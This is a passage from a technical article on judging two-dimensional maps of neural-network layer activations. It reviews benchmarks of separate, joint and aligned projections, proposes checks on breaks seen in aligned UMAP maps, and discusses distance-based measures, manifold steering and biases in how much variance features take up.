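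$$c_{i,l}=\|x_{i,l+1}-x_{i,l}\|,\qquad \kappa_{i,l}=\|p_{i,l+1}-p_{i,l}\|.$$

The stability score is the rank correlation between $c$ and $\kappa$ over all inputs and layers. It is 1 if inputs that move farther in the full space always move farther on the page, and around 0 if the two are unrelated.

This score comes from research on data that change over time. Applied to layers, it requires shared coordinates, so it suits the residual stream but not a plain network. It also counts a shift or rotation of the whole layer as movement. In the example of the square that turned and moved, all the corners travel 9 to 11 units, and an aligned map that correctly shows the shape as unchanged would get no credit. (The correlation is undefined when nothing moves on the page.) The analyst should therefore state whether $c$ is the raw movement or the movement after centring or Procrustes alignment.

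Pooling the layers can also inflate the score. Suppose every input moves about 1 unit between layers 1 and 2 and about 10 units between layers 2 and 3. A map that shows larger movements in the second step but orders the inputs randomly within each step would still have a pooled rank correlation of about 0.75. This problem is realistic because activations tend to grow with depth, but computing a separate correlation for each pair of layers easily avoids it.

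### A benchmark of separate, joint and movement-penalised maps

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Time-Dependent Multidimensional Projection Techniques*, Vernier, Garcia and colleagues (2020) ran nine methods on ten datasets that change over time. The datasets have 80 to 2,000 points and 10 to 108 time steps, and include football players' statistics over 19 rounds of a championship, sketches at successive stages of drawing, lists of numbers partway through sorting, and artificial clusters that approach, mix and separate. If each time step is treated as a layer, the benchmark's separate maps correspond to single-layer maps, and its joint maps correspond to joint maps across layers. Dynamic t-SNE, which penalizes the movement of points between time steps, is the closest method in the benchmark to an aligned map.

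The paper's definition of trustworthiness confuses the two kinds of error. It describes the score as a measure of missing neighbours and takes the ranks from the map. The first $k$ neighbours on the map can't have map ranks above $k$, so the printed formula would never give a score below 1. All the reported averages are below 1, so the software presumably used the standard ranks.

The table gives averages over the ten datasets. For the neighbour scores, Vernier and colleagues also averaged over 20 neighbourhood sizes, from 1% to 20% of the points.

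| Method | Trustworthiness | Share of neighbours kept | Rank correlation of movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate UMAP | 0.907 | 0.542 | 0.089 |
| Joint UMAP | 0.771 | 0.387 | 0.316 |
| Separate t-SNE | 0.921 | 0.573 | 0.002 |
| Joint t-SNE | 0.816 | 0.432 | 0.487 |
| Dynamic t-SNE | 0.808 | 0.408 | 0.192 |
| Separate PCA | 0.917 | 0.493 | 0.453 |
| Joint PCA | 0.904 | 0.485 | 0.673 |
| Joint autoencoder | 0.907 | 0.497 | 0.672 |
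| Joint variational autoencoder | 0.895 | 0.493 | 0.685 |

(An autoencoder is a small network that learns to compress each point to two numbers and reconstruct it from them. The variational kind adds randomness to the compressed numbers during training.)

With UMAP and t-SNE, separate maps represent each time step well, but movement between them is almost pure noise, with a correlation of 0.002 for t-SNE. Joint maps make the movement more meaningful but have considerably lower trustworthiness. UMAP's trustworthiness falls from 0.907 to 0.771, which is more than a quarter of the range between chance (about 0.5) and a perfect score of 1.

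Vernier and colleagues attribute the loss to the difficulty of placing the points of all the time steps on one page. Another likely reason is that a slowly changing point's neighbour list fills with its own earlier and later states, which is also why joint UMAP draws strands.

Joint PCA mostly avoids the trade-off. Its trustworthiness is only 0.013 lower than that of separate PCA, and its correlation of movement is 0.673 rather than 0.453. The autoencoders do about as well. These methods all learn one fixed function and apply it to every point, so a point that doesn't change can't move on the map. Separate PCA doesn't guarantee this because its axes can swap or turn between time steps, as Vernier and colleagues saw in the sketches.

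Joint PCA may not be the best choice for the layers of a language model. None of these datasets consists of successive layers, and in the residual stream, differences between layers can take up both axes. A map with high trustworthiness can also fail to show the structure of interest, as the addition study's PCA map failed to show the carries. Joint PCA keeps slightly under half of the true neighbours, compared with 57% for separate t-SNE.

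Surprisingly, dynamic t-SNE scored below joint t-SNE on all three measures, despite its penalty for movement. Vernier and colleagues found that it was very sensitive to its settings and seemed to have trouble optimising on at least two datasets. The comparison may also be a bit unfair. The penalty discourages all movement, whereas the stability score rewards movement in proportion to change in the full space, an aim that Rauber and colleagues had rejected. Dynamic t-SNE therefore wasn't designed to do well on that score, but its low trustworthiness is a problem either way.

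The benchmark did not include AlignedUMAP, the method behind the disputed map. Only one of the benchmark's datasets contains hidden activations. It follows 1,000 images through 30 epochs of training in the last hidden layer of an image classifier, with ten numbers per image. That is very different from 36 layers of 2,560 numbers. The results depended more on the dataset than on the method, and none of the six dataset traits that Vernier and colleagues examined was strongly related to stability. The average scores are therefore a poor guide to how a method will perform on a particular network.

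### Later comparisons

A second benchmark on the same ten datasets suggests that the trade-off is less strict than it first appeared. *Guided Stable Dynamic Projections* (Vernier, Comba and Telea, 2021) tested 13 methods, two of them new. The better new method runs t-SNE from each time step to the next and pulls every point towards its position in joint PCA. It was the third most stable method and the best at preserving distances. Only methods with poor stability preserved neighbours better. Because the pull is towards a fixed reference that treats all time steps alike, rather than towards another time step's layout, it should be less likely to impose the clusters of early layers on late ones. For layers, though, the reference would have joint PCA's crowding problem.

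The 2021 study also varied the strength of the pull from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-2}$. An intermediate strength often gave the best balance between the scores, but the best value differed between datasets. Across methods, stability correlated with the preservation of distances but not of neighbours, so a stable map can still separate neighbouring points within a layer.

Vernier and colleagues judged the maps of the image classifier's activations partly by eye. They expected the paths of the images to end in ten clusters, one per class, and four methods showed this. Joint UMAP was one of the four, despite its poor average scores, but joint PCA was not. This is weak evidence about which maps were right, because the expectation came from earlier maps of an easier dataset, and a map that shows the expected clusters could be exaggerating them.

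AlignedUMAP is missing from the 2021 benchmark too. *A Perturbation-Driven Framework for Sensitivity Analysis of Dimensionality Reduction* (Hasan, Jo and Fujiwara, 2026) tests single maps, not series. It makes small changes to the data, maps each version and tracks how the faithfulness scores respond. In one test, slight noise broke a narrow bridge in UMAP's maps of the Swiss roll. In another test, on resampled data, UMAP's distances varied much more between runs than t-SNE's did, though the two methods had similar average trustworthiness. Consistency between runs is therefore separate from faithfulness to the data, and a map needs both.

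Their results also show that PCA can be sensitive to outliers, even though it has no random element. On a dataset of worm cells, duplicating outliers until they made up 1% of the original number changed the PCA map so much that only one of several developmental paths remained visible. A robust version of PCA was more stable but had lower trustworthiness and continuity.

### Repeating the fit and varying the pull

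The rerun proposed for the addition study varies the seeds, the alignment strength and the layers. The five steps below, roughly in order of effort, extend it to any aligned map with an unexplained break. The first two adapt published practice, and the other three are proposals that nobody appears to have tried on the aligned layers of a language model. Each step should record the width of the break and the continuity of the inputs at its edges.

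The analyst should first repeat the fit several times, changing only the random seed. A break that appears in only some of the runs is an accident of the optimisation. If it appears in every run, chance is an unlikely explanation, but even ten out of ten only shows, with 95% confidence, that the break occurs in at least 74% of runs. All the runs also share UMAP's biases, so agreement between them doesn't show that the break is real. The spread between seeds also serves as the baseline for comparison in the later steps.

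Adding a little noise to the activations makes this step stricter. Hasan and colleagues used ten noisy versions of each dataset with five seeds for each. Because averages over all points could hide local damage, they also plotted the most variable points separately. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) found that adding 1% or 5% noise had little effect on the average quality of UMAP maps, but larger amounts lowered the scores for local structure. That study also combined several runs into one map, which scored about as well as individual runs on most measures. For a suspected break, counting the runs that contain it is more informative than a combined map, which could show a clean gap or a clean bridge even when the runs disagree.

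The second step is to vary the alignment strength, starting from zero, as Rauber and colleagues advised for dynamic t-SNE. If the break is still there at zero, the alignment didn't cause it. If the break appears only above a certain strength, and continuity at its edges drops at that same strength, the alignment is tearing the layer.

A gap in the map at zero alignment strength can also close as the strength rises. The score to check is then trustworthiness near the gap. If it falls, the alignment is creating false neighbours and probably hiding a real separation. If it stays the same and continuity improves, the gap was probably an error in the unaligned map.

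A sweep needs both scores for this reason. Continuity alone would favour any setting that closes gaps, including real ones.

### Changing which layers take part

The proposed third step is to fit the layer that shows the break together with only later layers, as in the addition rerun. If the break remains, a fit with only earlier layers helps to show whether the later layers cause it. The same two fits can also test whether a faint split in an early layer leaked back from a later one. If it did, the split should vanish when the later layers are left out.

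Leaving layers out also weakens the pull on the first remaining layer, because it now has neighbours on only one side. The break might close for that reason rather than because the early clusters are gone. A control is to fill the empty places with copies of that layer, which keeps the pull as strong as before without adding structure from other layers. If the break still closes, the structure of the earlier layers is the likely cause. If it closes only when the places are empty, the strength of the pull matters more than which layers it comes from.

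The fourth step, also a proposal, is to feed in the layers in reverse order. With a wide window, version 0.5.4 of AlignedUMAP pulls almost equally in both directions, so reversal should change very little. Because the data and the ties are the same, a difference larger than the spread between seeds would point to the starting layouts or an unfinished fit. With a window of 1, reversal makes the last layer the anchor, which is the simple test already described for that version. If the break appears in both orders, the test is less informative, because the break may be real or may come from the starting layout.

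*GPUMAP* (2026), which describes software that adds points to a UMAP map in batches, offers a loose precedent. Its developers tested the software by adding data in deliberately awkward orders. For a cylinder, they alternated between sections from opposite ends, so the connecting sections came last. The map kept the first sections apart and gradually joined them as the missing ones were added. For ten spheres, early splits also disappeared later. The order of the data affected the intermediate maps more than the final ones. That might not be true of aligned maps, where an early layer stays in the series and continues to influence the other layers' maps.

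### Artificial layers with a known answer

These steps don't measure how often the procedure would produce a break when the layer has none. The fifth step, also a proposal, measures this with artificial data. The simplest version is Rauber and colleagues' series of identical copies.

A test for tearing needs an artificial series with separate clusters in the early layers and one continuous curve in the late layers. The series should have the same number of inputs and layers as the real one, and a similar overlap between the neighbour lists of successive layers, because the alignment is probably more harmful when neighbours change a lot. It makes sense to build one version where each early cluster becomes its own stretch of the curve, and another where every stretch contains inputs from all the clusters. The addition study's curves should resemble the second version if the early clusters reflect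 the fourth digit, so if only the first version breaks, early clusters are a poor explanation for the breaks in that study.

The analyst also needs the opposite case, a late layer with a real gap, to see whether the alignment hides the gap. One could create such a gap in real activations by taking a curve that seems continuous and deleting all the inputs along a short section of it. The width of the gap is then known, and the rest of the data stays realistic. Deleting the same inputs from every layer keeps the rows matched.

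Comparing the two cases shows how strongly a break in the real map suggests a real gap. Suppose the continuous artificial curve breaks in 8 of 10 fits and the curve with a real gap breaks in all 10. A break in the real map then raises the odds of a real gap by a factor of $1.0/0.8=1.25$, which is almost no evidence. If the continuous curve broke in 1 fit of 10, the factor would be 10. These factors hold only to the extent that the artificial layers resemble the real ones. Ten fits also give only a rough estimate of each rate, so the analyst should run more before relying on a large factor.

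## Checking the structure without a map

An analyst can test a pattern seen on a map by measuring distances between the original activations. Even if the pattern holds up, the network may not use it. Testing that requires an intervention, which changes an activation while the network runs.

### Looking for a gap in the full space

The longest-step measure proposed for the addition study's curves can also be computed without a map, by running the chain between two stretches, such as the sums with carries of 0 and 1, through the original 2,560-number activations. Repeating the calculation on two halves of a single stretch gives a baseline. If the longest step between the two carries is no longer than the longest step between the two halves, there is no sign of a gap.

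Noise makes this harder in many dimensions. If independent noise alone puts every pair of activations at a squared distance of 1, a gap of 0.5 in the underlying curve lengthens a step only from 1 to $\sqrt{1.25}\approx1.12$, which is easy to miss. Projecting the activations onto the directions that separate the group averages helps. Those averages should come from a different half of the inputs than the activations being tested, because otherwise the projection can create some of the separation.

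Mapper graphs test the same connection by clustering. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova et al., 2026) uses them to compare models and layers. The method sorts the inputs into overlapping ranges of some quantity, clusters the activations within each range, and links two clusters whenever they share an input. TopoAlign's default quantity is the length of each activation, but the addition study's activations come after the final normalisation, which makes their lengths much more alike. The carry potential $\Phi$ would suit that study better. A range around $\Phi=1$ contains sums from both sides of the threshold, and their activations should form one cluster if the curve is continuous and two if it is broken. The result depends on how close points must be to count as one cluster, so this test needs a baseline as well.

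### Curve, sheet or cloud

UMAP can squeeze a wide band into a thin line, so a thin curve on a map doesn't show that the activations vary in only one way. A more direct check is to estimate the intrinsic dimension, which is the number of independent directions in which nearby points vary. If points are spread evenly over a $d$-dimensional surface, the number within a distance $r$ of any one of them grows as $r^d$. Doubling $r$ therefore doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet.

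One common estimator, TwoNN, needs only each point's distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. For evenly spread points,

$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}>x\right)=x^{-d},\qquad \hat d=\frac{N}{\sum_{i}\ln\left(r_{2,i}/r_{1,i}\right)}.$$

The median ratio is 2 on a curve, 1.41 on a sheet and only 1.07 in ten dimensions.

The estimate also depends on scale. A curve with a little noise in hundreds of coordinates looks high-dimensional at the distance between nearest neighbours, and one-dimensional only at distances much larger than the noise. Repeating the estimate on smaller and smaller random samples shows this, because the remaining points lie farther apart. An estimate that settles near 1 is evidence for a curve, but it doesn't show whether the curve is broken, because a curve cut into three pieces has the same dimension as an unbroken one.

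### Three measures of change between layers

Neighbour overlap measures how much a layer rearranges its inputs locally. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, measure it as the share of an input's distinct neighbours across two successive layers that appear at both. With $k$ neighbours per layer, of which the input keeps $m$, the share is

$$J=\frac{m}{2k-m}.$$

They average this over up to 500 inputs. A value of 1 means that every input kept all its neighbours.

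They measure global change separately. For each layer they find the $r$ directions with the most variance, where $r$ is the number needed to explain 95% of the variance in the final layer. These directions span a subspace, and the distance between two layers' subspaces is

$$d_{\mathrm{sub}}=\sqrt{\theta_1^2+\dots+\theta_r^2},$$

where the $\theta$s are the principal angles between them. All the angles are zero if the two subspaces coincide.

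A third measure compares the similarities among all the inputs at once. Lange, Kwok and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Networks as Paths on the Manifold of Neural Representations*, use angular CKA, which turns the CKA score into a distance. With $X$ and $Y$ as the centred activation tables of two layers, and $K_X=XX^\top$ as the table of similarities between inputs, the distance is

$$d_{\mathrm{CKA}}(X,Y)=\arccos\frac{\langle K_X,K_Y\rangle}{\|K_X\|\,\|K_Y\|}.$$

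The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. This distance ignores shifts, rotations and uniform scaling, so a layer that does only those things is at distance zero from the layer before it. The formula is noticeably biased when there are few inputs, and Lange and colleagues reduce the bias by leaving out each input's similarity to itself.

The square with corners A, B, C and D shows how differently the three measures behave. The table uses two neighbours per corner, straight-line distances and the plain CKA formula.

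| Change between layers | Neighbour overlap | Subspace distance | Angular CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square makes a quarter turn in its own plane | 1 | 0 | 0° |
| The square turns into a completely new plane | 1 | 2.22 | 0° |
| B and C swap places | 0.33 | 0 | 60° |
| The square stretches tenfold along one side | 1 | 0 | 44° |

No single column detects all four changes, and none detects the quarter turn, but the columns are more informative together. If the last layers in the addition study only rotate the answer into the output coordinates, neighbour overlap should stay high, angular CKA should stay low, and the subspace that holds the digit information should move. However, a fresh copy of the answer would give the same readings.

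Jiang and colleagues applied their measures to 31 models on the inputs of 30 benchmark tasks. Twenty-five of the models were embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, and six were base language models. In embedding models that read text in both directions, neighbour overlap differed by only 0.015 between the first and last thirds of the network. It rose by 0.144 in embedding models built on left-to-right language models, and by 0.121 in the base models. Neighbourhoods in left-to-right models therefore become more stable towards the end of the network. The path of the subspaces also bends most sharply there, at 89% of depth in the embedding models and 78% in the base models, compared with 56% in the models that read in both directions.

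The sizes of the subspace distances are harder to compare between models. The distance can't exceed $\tfrac{\pi}{2}\sqrt r$, so it depends on $r$, the number of directions needed for the final layer. The average step was 7.7 to 8.9 in the base models and 11.9 to 12.7 in the embedding models. The difference may only mean that a few very large coordinates hold most of the variance in the base models, which would make $r$ small.

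### The network as a path

Lange and colleagues treat each layer as a point and use angular CKA as the distance between points, so a network becomes a path from the input images to the correct labels. They trained image classifiers from the ResNet and VGG families on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They then measured each network's path on 1,000 test images and compared it with the shortest possible path.

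The paths were roundabout, although the researchers had expected training to straighten them so that every layer moved the representation towards the labels. Most of the angles between successive steps were just above 90 degrees, where 180 would be straight, and training made the turns sharper in shallow, wide networks. Steps were smaller in deeper networks, though even very deep ones had a few large steps.

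Lange and colleagues suggest three explanations. Angular CKA may be the wrong distance, networks may be inefficient, or a single layer may be unable to move in the direction of the shortest path. They think the last must be at least partly true, and the results for wide networks support it, since wide networks have more freedom in each layer and strayed less from the shortest path.

In a two-dimensional plot of the paths, different architectures trained on CIFAR-10 follow nearly the same route, while networks trained on another image dataset fork away. The fork is interesting, but the general shape is just the arc that a random walk produces, with the first axis running from input to output and the second going out and back. Random steps would also give right-angled turns, but chance can't fully explain them because the untrained networks turned less sharply.

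A path of this kind compares whole layers, so it can show that layer 24 changed a great deal. But a tear in one curve would barely change an average over all pairs of inputs.

### Paths of individual inputs

*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* follows single prompts instead. It uses 150 short prompts in five groups and three small language models (GPT-2, TinyLlama and Qwen2.5-1.5B). One of its measures is the average turning angle between successive updates, where zero means a straight path. The paths turned by 41 to 48 degrees on average for prompts that need several steps of reasoning, compared with 15 to 18 degrees for small variations in wording. The paper suggests that turning reflects the difficulty of the computation.

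Random steps would turn by about 90 degrees, so all these paths are much straighter than a random walk. This straightness is better evidence of consistent movement than a smooth arc on a PCA map. The movement may not depend on the prompt, though, since adding a similar vector at every layer would straighten every path.

The comparison between groups is less convincing. Untrained models are a sensible control, and the difference in turning fell below 3 degrees in them. But none of the paper's controls matches prompt length, and a reasoning problem is usually longer than a phrase like "a cat". Another control shuffles the activations instead of the updates, so it can't rule out a random walk.

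The study also measured separation directly, on vectors scaled to unit length, as the average distance between categories minus the average distance within them. For animals, vehicles and emotions, the difference peaked at 0.41 to 0.58 in the middle to late layers. With shuffled labels, the difference was 0.02 or 0.03.

The results for ambiguous words, such as "bank" in two different contexts, need more caution. In GPT-2, the distance between the two uses grew from 0.11 to 0.67, a factor of about 6.1, but the paper gives 5.6, and a figure caption gives 6.5, from "mock data". Until someone repeats the measurement, the paper is more useful as a list of measures to try than as a source of values. It also states that all its findings are correlations.

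### Going round a loop of inputs

Distances and angles between nearby activations can all be well behaved and still not fit into one consistent frame. For example, a traveller could carry an arrow from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around the equator, and back to the pole, without ever turning it relative to the ground. The arrow would end up pointing 90 degrees away from its original direction. The globe's curvature causes this net turn, which mathematicians call holonomy.

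Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Gauge-Invariant Representation Holonomy*, apply the idea to a layer's activations. They take a small loop of inputs, such as slightly altered versions of one image. For each step around the loop, they find the rotation that best aligns the activations near one input with those near the next. Multiplying these rotations around the loop gives a matrix $H$. If $H$ is not the identity matrix $I$, the rotations do not cancel out, and there may be no single set of axes that keeps its meaning across the whole layer. A direction that means "larger" near one input could then mean something slightly different near another.

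This is path dependence across inputs within one layer, not across layers as in an aligned map.

The idea is sounder than the measurements so far. The score is

$$h=\frac{\|H-I\|}{2\sqrt p},$$

where $p$ is the number of coordinates, and it runs from 0 to 1. In the first hidden layer of a digit classifier it was about $6\times10^{-7}$. With 512 coordinates, a turn in a single plane would have to be about a thousandth of a degree to give that score. Loops that never left their starting point gave up to $3\times10^{-7}$, and in one test so did networks with their nonlinear steps removed, which should give zero.

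Another problem is that the algorithm as printed uses the same set of centred activations at both ends of each step, so the best rotation for any network is no rotation. Much of what the study measured may therefore be rounding error. One toy comparison gave a larger effect. Shifting a digit around a four-step loop produced a score about 350 times as high in a network that handles shifts badly as in one built to handle them well. That result would be worth repeating with an estimator that compares two different sets of activations.

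### A layer can matter without moving the neighbours

None of these measures shows that the network depends on the structure being measured. For example, Jiang and colleagues used neighbour overlap both as a correlate of performance and as a guide for intervention.

Across the 25 embedding models, those with higher overlap in the late layers tended to score higher on the benchmark, with an average rank correlation of 0.58. Overlap was a poor guide, however, to which layers to skip while a model was running. The researchers skipped layers that left neighbours in place, since these seemed safe to remove. In 15 combinations of model and task, skipping 5% of the eligible layers by this rule lowered the score by 9.5% on average, compared with 4.8% for layers chosen at random. The rule was also worse than random, on average, when 10, 15 or 20% of the eligible layers were skipped.

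One possible reason is that a layer can rotate the activations and keep every neighbour, but the next layers' weights were trained on the rotated version. A rule based on subspace movement did better at the 5% budget, with a loss of 2.1%, but much worse at 20%, with a loss of 21.3%. The best rule at the two larger budgets removed layers whose clusters already resembled those of the final layer. Five models and three tasks are a small sample, but enough to show that a layer with little visible effect on the geometry isn't necessarily safe to remove.

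### Steering along a curve

Moving an activation along a particular shape and watching the output tests whether that shape matters. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this in Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They used four sets of answers: weekdays, months, letters and ages.

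They first averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, reduced the averages to 64 dimensions with PCA and fitted a smooth curve through them. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model normally gives each possible answer. They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path from one answer to another. One path followed the curve through the activations and the other was a straight line. Layer 28 is a few layers before the end, so the model still had to process the replaced activation, whereas the addition study made its push at the last layer.

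Along the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the likely answer became Tuesday and then Wednesday. On straight paths, probability jumped between non-adjacent answers, and near the middle, unrelated words sometimes had more total probability than any single answer.

| Answers | Correlation with output distances, along the curve | Correlation with output distances, straight line | Departure from normal outputs, curved path | Departure from normal outputs, straight path |
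|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Before any intervention, the correlations compare distances between activations with distances along the curve of outputs. The departures are the total amount by which the outputs strayed from that curve during steering. On average, they were 2.8 times as large for the straight paths.

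The weekday result also shows that a map can misrepresent shape. On a PCA plot, the days form a ring. If the activations lay on a flat circle and the model read them linearly, a straight line from Monday to Thursday would pass Tuesday and then Wednesday, although the signal would drop to about 22% of its full strength at the midpoint. The jumps suggest that the ring bends through more dimensions than the plot shows.

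Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, choosing a path along the curve of normal outputs and searching for activations that would produce it. The resulting activation paths resembled the fitted activation curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters and 0.47 for ages. Straight lines scored 0.23 to 0.42. This is good evidence that the curve wasn't just an artefact of how they fitted it.

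The researchers extended the forward test to two dimensions. After reading a long random walk over a 5 × 5 grid of arbitrary words, the model represented the grid as a curved sheet, and steering along one direction of the sheet changed the row but barely changed the column. In a small video model of a car in a valley, steering along the curved path moved the car smoothly uphill, while steering along the straight path gave blurred frames and then a jump. These decoded frames are more persuasive than the reported correlation of 0.99 for that model, which is weak evidence because the researchers calculated the model's "output" distribution from the distances between activations.

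The fitted curve passes through the average for every intermediate answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the benefit comes from the curvature or from passing through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday. A path of straight segments through the same averages would be a simple control. Steering also can't establish that real activations fill the space between the averages. There is no day between Monday and Tuesday, and the model may respond sensibly to a state that it never produces. For the addition curves, smooth steering from carry 0 to carry 1 at layer 26 would show that the later layers can use intermediate states, but checking whether ordinary sums produce those states requires the chain test in the full space.

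### Features that matter but take up little space

Two features can be equally important to a network but take up very different amounts of its geometry (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025, *Representation biases*). This is a reason to be careful with Wurgaft and colleagues' conclusion that geometry is the right basis for controlling a network.

In one example, a small network was trained to report two yes-or-no features of its input. A linear rule could compute the easy feature, but the hard one required a complicated nonlinear rule. The network learned both perfectly, including on new inputs, and read both from the same layer in the same way. But the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for about 5%.

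If each feature lies along a single direction, flipping the easy one moves an activation about $\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$ times as far as flipping the hard one. Inputs that differ only in the hard feature therefore look close together, even though the network produces different outputs for them. The leading PCA components showed clear clusters for the easy feature and no visible pattern for the hard one. The map accurately showed the largest differences in the full space.

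Comparisons between networks have the same problem. A network that computed both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to a network that computed only the easy feature, and very different from a network that computed only the hard feature. Even networks trained on the same hard task didn't look much like each other.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. Training on the hard feature first narrowed it. A nonlinear feature can also have several incompatible representations, which spreads its variance over more directions. Order also matters in transformers, where Lampinen (2024) found that features decoded earlier in the output sequence tend to be represented more strongly.

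The addition study's PCA map probably has this problem, since the carries are missing from it. The model needs the carry to produce the right digit, and the researchers found the carries because they knew what to look for.

### Whether interventions solve the problem

One reply to Lampinen and colleagues is that unequal variance is a fact about the network, not a bias. Changing a strongly represented feature takes a larger push, so the difference has consequences. Lampinen and colleagues are sympathetic to this but answer that analysts who treat variance as importance still draw the wrong conclusions.

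Another reply is to use a distance measure based on effects on the output, such as the pullback metric, which would count the two features more equally. Ignoring variance altogether would not work, because most directions in a layer may be noise. In the small network, all but two directions were irrelevant to the output. Lampinen and colleagues found similar problems with cosine similarity and doubt that changing the measure would be enough by itself.

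Interventions are a stronger reply, but they usually test a feature that someone has already found. The manifold-steering study chose its features by their labels, so it did not need weekdays to account for much of the variance. But its backward search covered only the first 32 principal components of the activations, so it could not have found a route through directions with less variance. A strong intervention can also overwhelm other mechanisms that normally contribute to the same answer, which makes the tested mechanism seem like the only one.

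The two studies are compatible. Steering along a curve can show that the network uses a structure the analyst has identified, while the argument about variance concerns structures the analyst has missed. Lampinen and colleagues illustrate the second point with an extreme case, homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. The calculation would be correct even though nothing in the intermediate states would look meaningful. They note that such schemes are too slow for many practical uses, and that pressure for efficiency may push networks towards simpler representations.

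They advise starting from the behaviour and accounting for all of it. For a map, this suggests removing the structure it shows, such as the directions that separate its clusters, and checking what the network can still do. Any abilities that survive depend on something the map doesn't show.
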